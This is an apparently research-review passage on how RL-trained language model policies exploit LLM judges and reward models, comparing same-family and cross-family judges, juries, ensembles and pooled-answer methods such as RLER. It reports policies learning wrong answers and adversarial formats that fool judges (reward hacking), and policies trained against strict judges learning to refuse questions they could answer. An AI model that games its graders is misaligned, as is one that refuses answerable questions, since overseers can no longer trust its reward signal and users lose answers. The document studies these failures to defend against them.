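The judge's family seemed to affect how the policy wrote. Fine-tuning had taught the policies to put the final answer after a fixed marker. With the Llama 3B judge, several switched to "The answer is", a common Llama phrasing. With OLMo 7B, they moved towards boxed answers or long prose. In one Llama run, the judge accepted 95% of wrong answers in the new format and 81% in the old one. This fits the idea that judges favour familiar text, but policies also drifted from the original format with some Qwen judges.

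### Judges from other families grading the same errors

Zhou trained Qwen3-4B on its own verdicts and then had other judges grade its answers from before and after training. Of the judges in the table, only the self-judge took part in that training. The figures come from one of three seeds and cover the model's wrong answers on a 1,319-question test set. The last column gives $h$, calculated from Zhou's figures with Wang's formula.

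| Judge | False-positive rate before | After | Rise in points | Rise as a share of the room left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (self-judge) | 65% | 91% | 26 | 73% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% | 25 | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 20 | 46% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 15 | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 9 | 17% |

The share of wrong answers accepted rose by more percentage points for all three Qwen judges than for the two judges from other families, which suggests that same-family judges are worse. But Gemma already accepted 76% of the wrong answers before training, so its rate could rise by at most 24 points. As a share of the maximum possible increase, Gemma's rate rose more than that of either of the larger Qwen judges.

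Llama still looks much safer on both measures, though it also accepted a smaller share of right answers after training. Zhou reports each judge's discrimination, the rate at which it accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. These figures imply that Llama accepted 75% of right answers before training and 65% afterwards, while the other judges' rates hardly changed. Something about the trained policy's answers apparently made Llama less likely to accept them, which would have held down its false-positive rate too. Llama's discrimination fell from 0.27 to 0.08, a loss of 70%, compared with 81% for the self-judge, 75% for Gemma, 72% for Qwen3-8B and 56% for Qwen3-14B.

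The self-judge's large loss is weak evidence about relatedness, because training optimised the answers for that judge. Among the other four judges, Qwen3-14B, which is from the policy's family, kept the most of its discrimination, and Gemma, which is from another family, lost the most. But Qwen3-14B also had the highest discrimination to begin with and Gemma the lowest, so ability could again explain the order.

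Zhou's replication with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge provides the figures for a crossed comparison. Before training, the Gemma judge accepted 54% of the Gemma policy's wrong answers and 76% of the Qwen policy's. The Qwen3-4B judge accepted 65% of the Qwen policy's and 35% of the Gemma policy's. The excess for a judge's own model is therefore

$$\frac{0.65 + 0.54 - 0.76 - 0.35}{2} = 0.04$$

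On this measure, these models accepted their own mistakes about 4 points more often. The estimate comes from one pair of models and has no confidence interval, and the two policies answered different numbers of test questions, so the true difference could well be zero.

A judge does not always favour its own model's answers. When Zhou used Llama-3.1-8B as both policy and judge, the judge accepted 13% of the policy's wrong answers, compared with 48% of the Qwen policy's. The Llama policy's mistakes may have been easier to spot, but Zhou does not report other judges' verdicts on them, which would help check this.

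In the Gemma runs, judges from other families also accepted errors that the policy had learned from one judge. In two seeds where training inflated the Gemma judge's pass rate, the Qwen judge's false-positive rate rose from 35% to 62% and 64%. In a third seed, neither the Gemma judge's pass rate nor the Qwen judge's false-positive rate rose.

Wang found less overlap. When the Llama 3B judge graded wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges, $h$ was between 0.07 and 0.36 for answers learned from the two larger Qwen judges. For answers learned from the smallest, $h$ was 0.05 with one policy and −0.18 with the other, meaning that Llama accepted about as many as before training or fewer. But when Wang trained the same two policies using that Llama judge for reward, $h$ reached 0.83 and 0.80. An outside judge can catch errors that a policy learned from another judge and still reward new errors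 when it becomes the training judge.

### Training on a Llama judge instead of the policy's own model

Zhou also trained the Qwen3-4B policy with Llama-3.1-8B as its judge. After training, the judge-truth gap was 40 points, with a standard deviation of 9 over three seeds. The self-judge's gap on the same 128 questions was 61 points.

Most of this 21-point difference probably existed before training. The policy started with 31% accuracy on these questions. The formula for the judge-truth gap, using the error rates from the full test set, gives a starting gap of about 26 points for the Llama judge and 44 for the self-judge. On this rough estimate, training added 14 points with the Llama judge and 17 with the self-judge, a difference well within the variation between seeds. The Llama judge's advantage seems to come mainly from being stricter, which also led it to reject about 25% of right answers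 before training, compared with 4% for the self-judge.

Strictness can depend more on the judge's instructions than on its family. In Zhou's best-of-16 experiment, the judge-truth gap was 59 points when Qwen3-1.7B chose from its own programs. When other judges chose from the same programs, the gap was 38 points for Qwen3-8B and 52 for Gemma-3-12B. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was −11 points with a strict instruction and +72 with a lenient one. Rewording the prompt changed that judge's gap by 83 points, much more than the differences between families. A comparison of training judges that doesn't equalise their strictness could therefore favour either the same-family judge or the one from another family.

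### The case for a reward model of the policy's own lineage

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, advise developers to build the reward model from the policy's own lineage, despite the usual worry about related judges. Their policies improved much less with reward models built from a different starting point.

The policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that the Allen Institute for AI had fine-tuned on example answers. Malik and colleagues trained it against 17 reward models using PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates the expected reward with a separate network instead of a group average. They scored each policy on nine tasks. Before PPO, the policy averaged 54.1, and the institute's DPO-trained version averaged 60.3. The table leaves out three deliberately bad reward models and two built from a later Tulu checkpoint. Policies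 trained against those last two averaged 59.8 and 59.9.

| Reward model built from | Preference data | Number of reward models | Score on RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 score | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 1 | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 6 | 49.8–60.0 | 48.0–53.6 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
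| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 2 | 71.9–72.9 | 55.7–56.4 | 54.5–55.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 1 | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |

The Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at choosing among 16 answers from the policy that PPO then trained, so low ability can't explain their poor results. The preference data can't explain them either, because the Tulu-based models used the same data and led to scores 3 to 6 points higher. The difference remained when Malik and colleagues repeated the runs with a weaker KL penalty.

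The Tulu and Llama reward models in Malik and colleagues' experiment both descend from the Llama 3.1 8B base and differ in their later fine-tuning. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a reward model from another family, such as Qwen or Gemma, would have done. Malik and colleagues tested only reward models with the same tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) as the policy, because other combinations are complicated to implement.

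They didn't test why lineage mattered, but several explanations are plausible. A reward model that starts from the policy's own checkpoint may represent the policy's text more accurately, including the unusual text that appears as training changes the policy. That would explain why the Llama-based models did well at choosing among ordinary samples and badly in PPO. Reward models also tend to favor text from the model they were built on, so with a Llama-based one, much of the allowed drift might go toward making the policy write more like Llama. The spread of the scores could also matter, because PPO weighs the reward against a KL penalty, and more widely spread scores make that penalty relatively weaker. The second penalty setting makes this last explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

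The advantage of a reward model closely related to the policy doesn't rule out mistakes that the two share. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs, which hides any later decline. Zhou and Wang measured what happens when a policy keeps optimising against a judge's mistakes. A related reward model could well give the most useful signal early in training and still reward shared mistakes later.

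### Judge swaps that made little difference

*DRT* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) repeated a full training run with judges from three developers. The policy was Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a vision-language model that had first been fine-tuned to reason in a compressed notation. The judge compared each step of the policy's reasoning with a reference solution, and the reward combined the correctness of the final answer with credit for individual steps. Fine-tuning alone gave an average accuracy of 61.7% on five benchmarks. After 200 steps of GRPO, the average accuracy with each judge was as follows.

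| Training judge | Average accuracy | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 449 |
| Qwen3-14B | 66.2% | 378 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66.7% | 284 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 67.2% | 207 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 66.9% | 213 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.5% | 260 |

The result for the largest Qwen judge fell between those for the two judges from other families, and the gap between the smallest and largest Qwen judges was much larger than any gap between developers at the top end. Xu and colleagues give only one result per judge, so differences of a few tenths of a point cannot be distinguished from noise.

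They also had GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.5-Flash grade the policy's answers from the start, middle and end of a training run that used the largest Qwen judge. The average reward rose from 0.60 to 0.92 with the Qwen judge, from 0.60 to 0.87 with GPT-5.5, and from 0.62 to 0.89 with Gemini. Both outside judges therefore showed a gain of 0.27, about 85% of the Qwen judge's 0.32. The remaining 0.05 may come from the policy adapting to its judge, but GRPO would cause that with any judge. Attributing it to the shared model family would require the reverse test, in which the Qwen judge grades policies trained with GPT-5.5 or Gemini as the judge.

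These judges had correct solutions to compare with. Krumdick and colleagues showed that judges with a correct reference grade reasonably well even on questions they can't answer, so we would expect a shared gap in knowledge to matter much less here. The result is good evidence that the judge's developer hardly matters when the judge has a correct solution, but we can infer very little from it about judges that grade without one.

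The cross-family check in the dementia-care study also can't show how training with a same-family judge compares with training with a judge from another family. Song and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 score the finished policies, but all the policies that learned from a judge had the same Qwen3.5 judge. In their own method, part of the reward also came from a fixed rule instead of the judge. The rule converted the simulated patient's behaviour into a distress score from 0 to 3 and rewarded the policy for lowering it.

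Changing how a judge works can matter a great deal even if its base model stays the same. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, the reasoning judges resisted exploitation better than the other judges, though all were fine-tuned from Qwen3-1.7B. But Wang notes that policies trained with the reasoning judges used adversarial outputs to earn part of their high scores from gpt-oss-120b. So some of what they learned also worked on a much larger judge from another developer.

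Wang also cites an experiment by Raychev and colleagues (2025), from a paper that the ICLR conference rejected. The experiment varied the size of both the policy and the reward model within the Qwen3 family. The reward model's size had the largest effect, even when the reward model was far larger than the policy. Like the Qwen results in *DRT*, this shows how much a judge's ability can change the outcome when the family stays the same.

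### The missing crossed experiment

None of these researchers trained policies from several families against judges from those same families. Wang came closest by measuring the depth of exploitation when the 0.5-billion-parameter policy was trained against judges from different families, but those results cover only one policy.

| | Qwen judge (7B) | Llama judge (8B) | OLMo judge (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
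| Qwen policy | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Llama policy | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| OLMo policy | not tested | not tested | not tested |

With all nine entries, one could subtract the average of the six cross-family results from the average of the three same-family results. This extends the crossed comparison from two models to three and again assumes that the effects of judge and policy add. A positive difference would mean that policies exploit judges from their own family more than judges from other families. If the Qwen judge were simply the best of the three, the Llama and OLMo policies would also exploit it least.

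The effects won't add when the policy already fools the judges almost every time. If it can fool both judges on 98% of the available answers, the comparison can show almost no difference, so the judges should be similar in ability and good enough to reject at least some of the wrong answers. Their ability should be measured on answers written by a model outside the experiment, so that matching the judges doesn't remove the effect of blind spots shared with the policy. The judges should also accept right answers at the same rate, as in Wang's design, and the policies should start with similar accuracy.

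To separate the effect of sharing a base model from that of sharing only a model family, each policy would need two judges of similar ability, one built on the policy's own base and one on another base from the same developer. A judge built on a small policy's base is hard to match in ability with larger judges, so this comparison would need policies of perhaps 7 or 8 billion parameters.

The basic version would take little computing time. In Wang's later runs, a pairing with the 0.5-billion-parameter policy took 2.5 to 4.4 hours on an A100 graphics processor for four seeds of 200 steps, so nine such pairings would take less than 40 hours. The smallest Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2 models have about a billion parameters and would take somewhat longer. If results for the other pairings vary between seeds as much as the small policy's did with the two 3-billion-parameter judges, four seeds per pairing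 would be enough to measure the same-family effect for any two families to within about 0.07. That is precise enough to detect an effect as large as the 0.15 difference between Qwen 3B and Llama 8B.

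## Whether juries and reward-model ensembles reduce the amplification

A policy can exploit a replacement judge too, so developers can instead score each answer with several judges and combine the scores. A mistake then earns the full reward only if more than one judge misses it. Researchers call a group of prompted judges a jury or panel, and a group of reward models an ensemble. How much either helps depends on whether its members make different mistakes.

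### Combining the scores

Suppose three judges score three answers from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as a vote to accept. The table shows what reward each answer earns under five rules.

| Rule | Right answer (0.8, 0.7, 0.6) | Mistake that one judge catches (0.9, 0.9, 0.2) | Mistake that all three miss (0.9, 0.8, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Median | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
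| Majority vote | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.79 |

The last two rules are the cautious ones. Taking the minimum lets any judge veto an answer (with yes-or-no verdicts, every judge must say yes), and subtracting the standard deviation penalizes disagreement. Both rules score the second answer well below the right one. But no rule ranks the third answer below the right one, because the judges agree about it.

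Reward models need an extra step before their scores can be combined by minimum or median. Training on pairs fixes only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same question. One model might therefore score every answer to a question 5 points higher than another does, and the minimum would always come from the second model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, avoided this by adding a penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero.

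### Counting effective votes

If $k$ judges have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$ and an average pairwise correlation $\bar\phi$, the variance of their average error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\left[1 + (k-1)\bar\phi\right]$$

For $n$ independent judges it would be $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

With no correlation, this is simply $k$. With any positive correlation, it approaches $1/\bar\phi$ as the jury grows.

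Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth

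$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18$$

independent votes. The first five judges already provide 1.96 of these. Doubling the panel to 18 similar judges would bring the total to 2.35, and no number of them could take it past $1/0.391$, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% when Kohli simulated independent judges with the same individual error patterns. The best single judge, Qwen3-32B, scored 71.8%, and on two other datasets the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. More sophisticated vote weighting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the simulated independent judges, even when the weights were set using the correct labels.

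Some of this correlation may come from the labels. Kohli chose a third of the items from those that people disagreed about most, and judges count as sharing an error when they all side with a sizeable minority of annotators. But the panel was also worth only 2.0 votes on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers, so ambiguous sentences can't fully explain the correlation. The finding about the best single judge also has limited practical use, because a developer needs gold labels to know which judge is best.

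More importantly for training, the formula describes only how a panel's errors vary together on a fixed set of items, not how common those errors are or how common they become once a policy is optimized against the panel.

### Ensembles and juries from 2022 to 2024

Gleave and Irving reported disappointing results with reward-model ensembles in 2022, and suspected that the members were too alike because they shared a pretrained model. Coste and colleagues (2023) were more optimistic in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, which used synthetic preference labels. Eisenstein and colleagues then used human labels and tested Gleave and Irving's suspicion directly.

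"Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but do not Eliminate Reward Hacking" compares two kinds of reward-model ensemble. Google's T5 model was pretrained from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five versions differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. Each version was then fine-tuned into a reward model five times, again with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per task and size with nearly identical accuracy on ordinary validation data. A "pretrain ensemble" combined five models from different pretraining runs, and a "finetune ensemble" combined five from the same run, which therefore shared a base model.

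When one reward model picked the best of several answers, others built on the same base also overrated its picks, while those built on a different base rated them markedly lower. With the largest reward models choosing among summaries, the chosen summary beat the policy's ordinary output 85.3% of the time for a single reward model, 87.3% for an ensemble sharing one base model (a finetune ensemble) and 90.0% for an ensemble with different base models (a pretrain ensemble). Sharing a base model thus reduced the ensemble's gain over a single model from 4.7 points to 2.0. These win rates come from a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, but a prompted PaLM 2 judge without that training also rated ensembles above single models. The rule for combining scores mattered less, though the mean was usually the best or close to it and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives.

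This is the clearest evidence that sharing base weights makes graders make correlated errors, since everything else about the pretraining was the same. However, it covers small models from 2023 and compares graders with each other, not with the policy.

Reinforcement learning still exploited errors that even the members of pretrain ensembles shared. In the preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After training against a pretrain ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the policy was trained for quality, and they became short and omitted numbers when it was trained for factual accuracy. Three of the five ensemble members produced a similar rise in lists when used alone, and all five changed the length of the summaries in the same direction as the ensemble did. Eisenstein and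 colleagues suggest that training takes the policy far from the preference data, where the reward models all extrapolate in the same wrong direction, so a cautious rule has no disagreement to penalize.

Verga and colleagues applied the idea to prompted judges in *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024). According to Kohli, their panels of smaller models from different families outperformed a single large judge on six datasets. This is compatible with Kohli's own result, because Verga and colleagues compared panels with the average individual judge, while Kohli compared them with the best one. Neither study trained a policy on a panel's verdicts.

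### Training against a unanimous panel

Zhou tested a panel in two ways. In the first, Qwen3-4B trained on its own verdicts. A panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B then graded its wrong answers to 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems, accepting an answer only if all three judges did. The table shows the share of wrong answers accepted in one of three seeds, and the share the panel would have accepted if the judges' errors had been independent.

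| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| All three, if independent | 24% | 47% |
| All three, measured | 44% | 55% |

The measured rate after training averaged 65% over the three seeds. The panel, which added two judges to Llama, was hardly stricter than Llama alone.

After training, the errors of any two judges had a correlation of 0.29 to 0.38, which makes the panel worth 1.7 to 1.9 independent votes. The panel passed more than half of the wrong answers, even though it was fairly diverse by that count. Judges with the same individual rates but independent errors would still have passed 47%. Dependence between their errors added 20 percentage points before training and 8 after, in each case about 83% of the most it could have added given Llama's rate. The panel therefore passed a larger share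 of wrong answers after training because each judge did, not because their errors became more closely linked.

The second test used the panel's unanimous verdict as the reward. Over three seeds on 128 questions, the share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy stayed the same. With Qwen3-4B as the only judge, the share had risen from 65% to 89% on the same questions. The panel rewarded fewer wrong answers at every stage, but it also accepted only 77% of right answers at the start, so part of its advantage comes from being stricter with all answers.

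But the panel did not slow the amplification much. From these error rates and the policy's starting accuracy of 31%, we can estimate that the judge-truth gap grew from 22 to 45 points with the panel and from 44 to 61 with the single judge. The panel's gap was smaller throughout but grew by more. Qwen3-14B, which took no part in the training, accepted 56% of the policy's wrong answers before training with the panel and 85% after. Its rate had risen only from 57% to 77% when the policy trained on its own verdicts, though on a different set of questions. Zhou takes this as a sign that answers that fool three judges also fool a fourth. The evidence would be stronger if Qwen3-14B were not from the same family as the policy and one of the panel members.

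### Zhou's argument that no voting rule escapes

Zhou offers a general reason to expect this. Suppose every judge responds to a common signal $s$, the plausibility of the answer. Judge $i$ accepts a wrong answer with probability $q_i(s)$, which never falls as $s$ rises, and the judges' verdicts are independent once $s$ is fixed. For a unanimous panel,

$$\text{FPR}_{\text{panel}} = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\prod_i q_i(s)\right] \geq \prod_i \mathbb{E}_s\left[q_i(s)\right]$$

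where FPR is the false-positive rate. The inequality holds because the judges' acceptance rates rise and fall together.

A voting rule is monotone if an extra vote to accept can never turn acceptance into rejection. Majority, unanimity and every threshold between them are monotone. To prove that the result holds for every monotone rule, Zhou assigns each judge a random number between 0 and 1, keeps it fixed as $s$ changes, and has the judge accept when $q_i(s)$ is at least that number. Raising $s$ can then only turn rejections into acceptances, so the panel's acceptance probability cannot fall. That probability is also at least $\prod_i q_i(s)$, the probability that every judge accepts, so the panel is nearly certain to accept when all the judges are.

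Suppose half of the wrong answers look plausible and half don't, and each of three judges accepts 80% of the plausible ones and 20% of the others. Each judge then has a false-positive rate of 50%, and the correlation between any two judges is 0.36, which is within the range Zhou measured. Requiring all three judges to accept an answer lets through 26% of wrong answers, about twice the 12.5% expected from independent judges. If training makes every wrong answer look plausible, the unanimous rule lets through 51% and a majority vote lets through 90%.

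The proof is sound, but it establishes less than "no escape" suggests. Any rule that accepts an answer when all judges accept it will also accept any wrong answer that fools them all. Whether such answers exist and whether the policy can find them are empirical questions. If one judge's acceptance rate levels off at 10% however plausible the answer, a panel that requires unanimity can never pass more than 10%, although a majority vote would outvote that judge. The assumption that $q_i(s)$ keeps rising seems doubtful for factual questions. If a judge can correctly name the capital of Australia, there is no reason to expect it to accept "Sydney" more often because the sentence is well written.

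This explanation fits Zhou's arithmetic problems better. All three judges accepted more wrong answers after training, including the two that had not supplied the reward. After training, all three accepted 255 wrong answers that they had not all accepted before, including 117 that none of them had accepted. Positive correlations between the judges' errors would be weaker support on their own, because questions that are hard for every judge also produce them.

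Judges that were better at the task shared fewer errors. On 120 recent programming problems, Zhou's panel of Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B unanimously accepted 16% of an untrained policy's wrong programs, while its strictest member alone accepted 26%. If the judges' errors had been independent, the panel would have accepted 7%, so correlation removed about half of the improvement that the panel could have made over its strictest member. Zhou did not train a policy against this panel.

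### Agreeing on right answers and on wrong ones

Li and Hai estimate the dependence between judges separately for good and bad items. The two have opposite effects on a unanimous jury, which a single correlation would hide. Suppose three judges each accept 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If their verdicts are independent within each group, the jury accepts about 73% of right answers and 3% of wrong ones. If the judges always agree, it accepts 90% and 30%, so dependence on good items helps the jury and dependence on bad items hurts it.

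| How the judges' verdicts are related | Right answers the jury accepts | Wrong answers the jury accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent on both | 73% | 3% |
| Identical on both | 90% | 30% |
| Identical on right answers, independent on wrong ones | 90% | 3% |
| Independent on right answers, identical on wrong ones | 73% | 30% |

The best jury agrees about right answers and disagrees about wrong ones, and the average correlation can't distinguish it from the worst.

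In Li and Hai's model, judge $i$ gives an item of type $\theta$ (good or bad) the hidden score

$$Z_i = \sqrt{\rho_\theta}\,W + \sqrt{1-\rho_\theta}\,\varepsilon_i$$

where $W$ is a component that all judges share, $\varepsilon_i$ belongs to one judge, and both are standard normal. The judge accepts when the score falls below a cut-off that matches its acceptance rate for that type. More judges average out the $\varepsilon_i$ but not $W$. If each judge is right with probability $p$ above one half, the error of a majority vote therefore approaches

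$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho_\theta}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $p = 0.8$ and a correlation of 0.6, about the average they measured between open models from different families, an unlimited number of judges would reduce the error only from 20% to 14%. A majority of three samples from one model reduced the average loss by just 0.001, so asking the policy's own model three times does not make a useful jury.

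If the judges' votes are more dependent on one another for bad items than for good ones, a unanimous vote can be weaker evidence that an answer is right than a split vote. Suppose half of all answers are right, and each of five judges independently accepts 80% of them. Because of a shared blind spot, all five judges accept one wrong answer in five, and each independently accepts 5% of the other wrong answers. Answers with five votes are then right only 62% of the time, while those with four votes are almost always right. A rule that rewarded only answers with exactly four votes would not be monotone, so Zhou's proof would not cover it. The rule would also discard about 59% of the right answers, and the policy could learn to write wrong answers that four judges accept. Li and Hai found nearly equal average correlations on good and bad items, so this reversal is probably uncommon before training.

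They also tested how much accounting for correlated errors improves the choice of voting threshold. For each jury, they estimated error rates and correlations on half of the items, chose the number of votes required for acceptance, and measured the loss on the other half. Across a range of relative weights for false acceptances and false rejections, the average loss was 60.3 for a simple majority, 52.5 for the best threshold assuming independence, and 50.8 for the best threshold given the estimated correlations. Most of the improvement came from matching the threshold to the weights. When the jury's verdict serves as a reward, the appropriate weights depend on the task. Accepting wrong answers did more harm than rejecting right ones in Tan and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, but a policy that can say "I don't know" may learn to refuse whole categories of questions when the jury is too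 strict.

### A majority of five that rejected the same right answers

Yue and Vance trained such policies against a jury of Qwen, Mistral, Gemma, OLMo and Granite judges with 8 to 13 billion parameters. At least three judges had to accept an answer. The judges graded the untrained policy's answers once, and those verdicts served as a fixed answer key. Yue and Vance set the thresholds so that the jury accepted 35% of answers, as they had for the strict single judges.

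The jury was better than its members at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its AUC was 0.96 for the Qwen policy's answers and 0.90 for Llama's, compared with 0.90–0.94 and 0.82–0.87 for single judges. But it rejected eleven of the twelve right training answers about capitals of former states for Qwen, and ten of the twelve for Llama. After training, the Qwen policy refused to name 85% of the other former-state capitals it had known, and Llama refused 95%. Strict single judges had caused losses of 53–82% for Qwen and 89–98% for Llama, so the jury was at least as harmful as most of them.

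The jury members often rejected the same correct answers. Among four of the judges, when one rejected a correct answer in this dataset, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76–88% of the time. A majority vote removes rejections made by only one judge but keeps those shared by most of them, which in this dataset fell in a single category.

The jury's strictness also limited how much its better judgment could help, since any grader that accepts only 35% of Llama's answers must reject at least 58% of the right ones. Yue and Vance describe a looser jury, set to accept as many wrong answers as single judges do when they accept half of all answers. It rejected 16% of the Qwen policy's right answers and 30% of Llama's, while single judges rejected 26–29% and 41–43%. It also rejected only two of the twelve former-state answers for Qwen and four for Llama. They did not train a policy on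 this jury. Policies trained on single judges that rejected at most two of the twelve lost no more than 12% of the category, and those trained on judges that rejected four to six lost 5–65%. If juries affect training as single judges do, Qwen would probably avoid most of the loss with the looser jury, and Llama might or might not.

### Pooling the answers of several policies

Tan and colleagues report a more favourable result with RLER, their method for stopping a policy from confirming its own mistakes. Several copies of one model answer the same question, and the reward depends on how often an answer appears in the combined pool, not on grades from the copies. The copies train on different questions, so their tendencies diverge.

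Suppose the first copy gives a particular mistake five times and the right answer three times, while the second gives the mistake once, the right answer five times and other answers twice. The first copy's own vote would reward the mistake. In the pool of 16, the right answer leads by eight to six. RLER then mixes a hard reward (the majority vote) with a soft one (the answer's share of the pool):

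$$r = (1-\alpha)\,\bar p_{\text{answer}} + \alpha\,\mathbf{1}[\text{answer is the most common}]$$

The weight $\alpha$ is the leading answer's share of the pool, adjusted for how confidently the copies wrote it. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the right answer receives 0.75 and the mistake receives 0.19. RLER also uses disagreement to choose which answers to train on, taking fewer instances of the leading answer when its lead is weak. At the end, it merges the copies' parameters into one model.

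RLER averaged 37.5% accuracy on six competition-mathematics tests with two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The best earlier self-rewarding method scored 35.3%, and training on correct answers gave 38.9%. The reported 6.2% gain over the earlier method is relative and equals 2.2 percentage points, most of it from two tests. The lead was 1.7 points with Llama-3.1-8B, and 0.3 points with Qwen2.5-7B on questions from many subjects.

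On synthetic arithmetic, where RLER used four copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Tan and colleagues separated its parts.

| Reward | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of one policy | 57.4% |
| One policy, hard and soft rewards mixed | 63.2% |
| Majority vote of the ensemble | 67.6% |
| Ensemble, hard and soft rewards mixed | 69.6% |
| The same, with answers selected by disagreement | 71.5% |
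| Correct answers | 93.2% |

Pooling accounts for 10.2 of the 14.1 points gained over a single policy's vote, and selection by disagreement accounts for 1.9. Pooling mattered less on competition mathematics. A single policy with mixed rewards scored 36.0% there, compared with 33.0% for its plain vote, which leaves at most 1.5 points for pooling and selection together.

The copies also complemented each other less later in training. The pooled vote was 0.5 points more accurate than the average copy at the start, 4.9 points more accurate two fifths of the way through, and 2.1 points more accurate at the end. With the total number of answers held fixed, using four or eight copies instead of two changed the final accuracy by at most 0.3 points.

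### What explains the different results

| | Zhou | Yue and Vance | Tan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Three judges from three families | Five judges from five families | Two to eight copies of the policy's model |
| What they contribute | Verdicts on the policy's answers | Verdicts on the policy's answers | Answers of their own |
| Combining rule | Unanimity | Majority | Share of the pool |
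| Task | Grade-school mathematics with reasoning suppressed | Factual questions, with the option to refuse | Arithmetic, competition mathematics and general questions |
| Main measure | Wrong answers accepted | Known answers refused | Accuracy |

Relatedness among the members can't explain the split on its own. The copies in Tan and colleagues' ensemble share a base model, so by that measure the ensemble should have done worst. The comparison of pretraining seeds showed that relatedness matters when the rest of the method stays the same, but other differences outweigh it here. Selecting training answers by disagreement can't explain the split either, because the ensemble had most of its advantage without that step.

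The task explains part of the difference. Arithmetic mistakes can scatter over many numbers, so two copies that both fail often give different wrong answers, and the right answer can still get the most votes, whereas every judge has the same doubt about former states. But the task doesn't explain all of it, because a prompted judge did worse than voting on the same problems in all of Tan and colleagues' comparisons. Yue and Vance's results show a similar pattern for factual questions. When they rewarded an answer only if all 32 of the untrained policy's samples agreed on it, a rule about as strict as the jury, Qwen refused 24% of the questions about capitals of former states and Llama refused 59%, compared with 85% and 95% under the jury.

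Whether the members judge a given answer or produce their own is therefore the difference that best fits all three studies. Several judges can accept the same wrong answer for the same superficial reason. Copies in a pool have to produce that wrong answer themselves, which is less likely unless they share the misconception behind it. This is still an inference, because no one has yet run both kinds of ensemble with the same models and problems.

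The results are also closer than they appear, because the studies use different standards of comparison. Tan and colleagues measured improvement over a policy that rewards itself. By that standard Zhou's panel helped too, since it accepted 73% of wrong answers after training, while the single judge accepted 89%. Measured against correct answers, RLER still fell 21.7 points short on arithmetic. The share of problems that its policy solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 89.2% to 75.8%, so the copies had settled on shared mistakes for many problems that the untrained model could sometimes solve.

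## Judges that answer the question themselves before grading

A judge that reads a finished answer may accept it because it looks right, and a judge from another model family can make the same mistake. Instead of replacing the judge, developers can have it work out its own answer before grading. A convincing but wrong answer should then help the policy less, and the judge's ability to solve the problem matters more.

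### Recompute, commit first or solve blind

Zhou tested three such procedures. In the recompute procedure, the judge sees the policy's answer and is told to solve the problem itself before scoring and to reject the answer if uncertain. In the commit-first procedure, the judge also sees the policy's answer but has to write "My answer:" and its own result before comparing the two. In the blind-solve procedure, the judge sees only the question and answers it. In both the commit-first and blind-solve procedures, the policy's answer passes only if it matches the judge's.

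The table shows how often Qwen3-4B accepted wrong answers from a Qwen3-4B policy that had trained on its ordinary verdicts.

| Procedure | Judge sees the policy's answer | What decides | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grading | Yes | The judge's score | 89% |
| Recompute | Yes | The judge's score | 71.9% |
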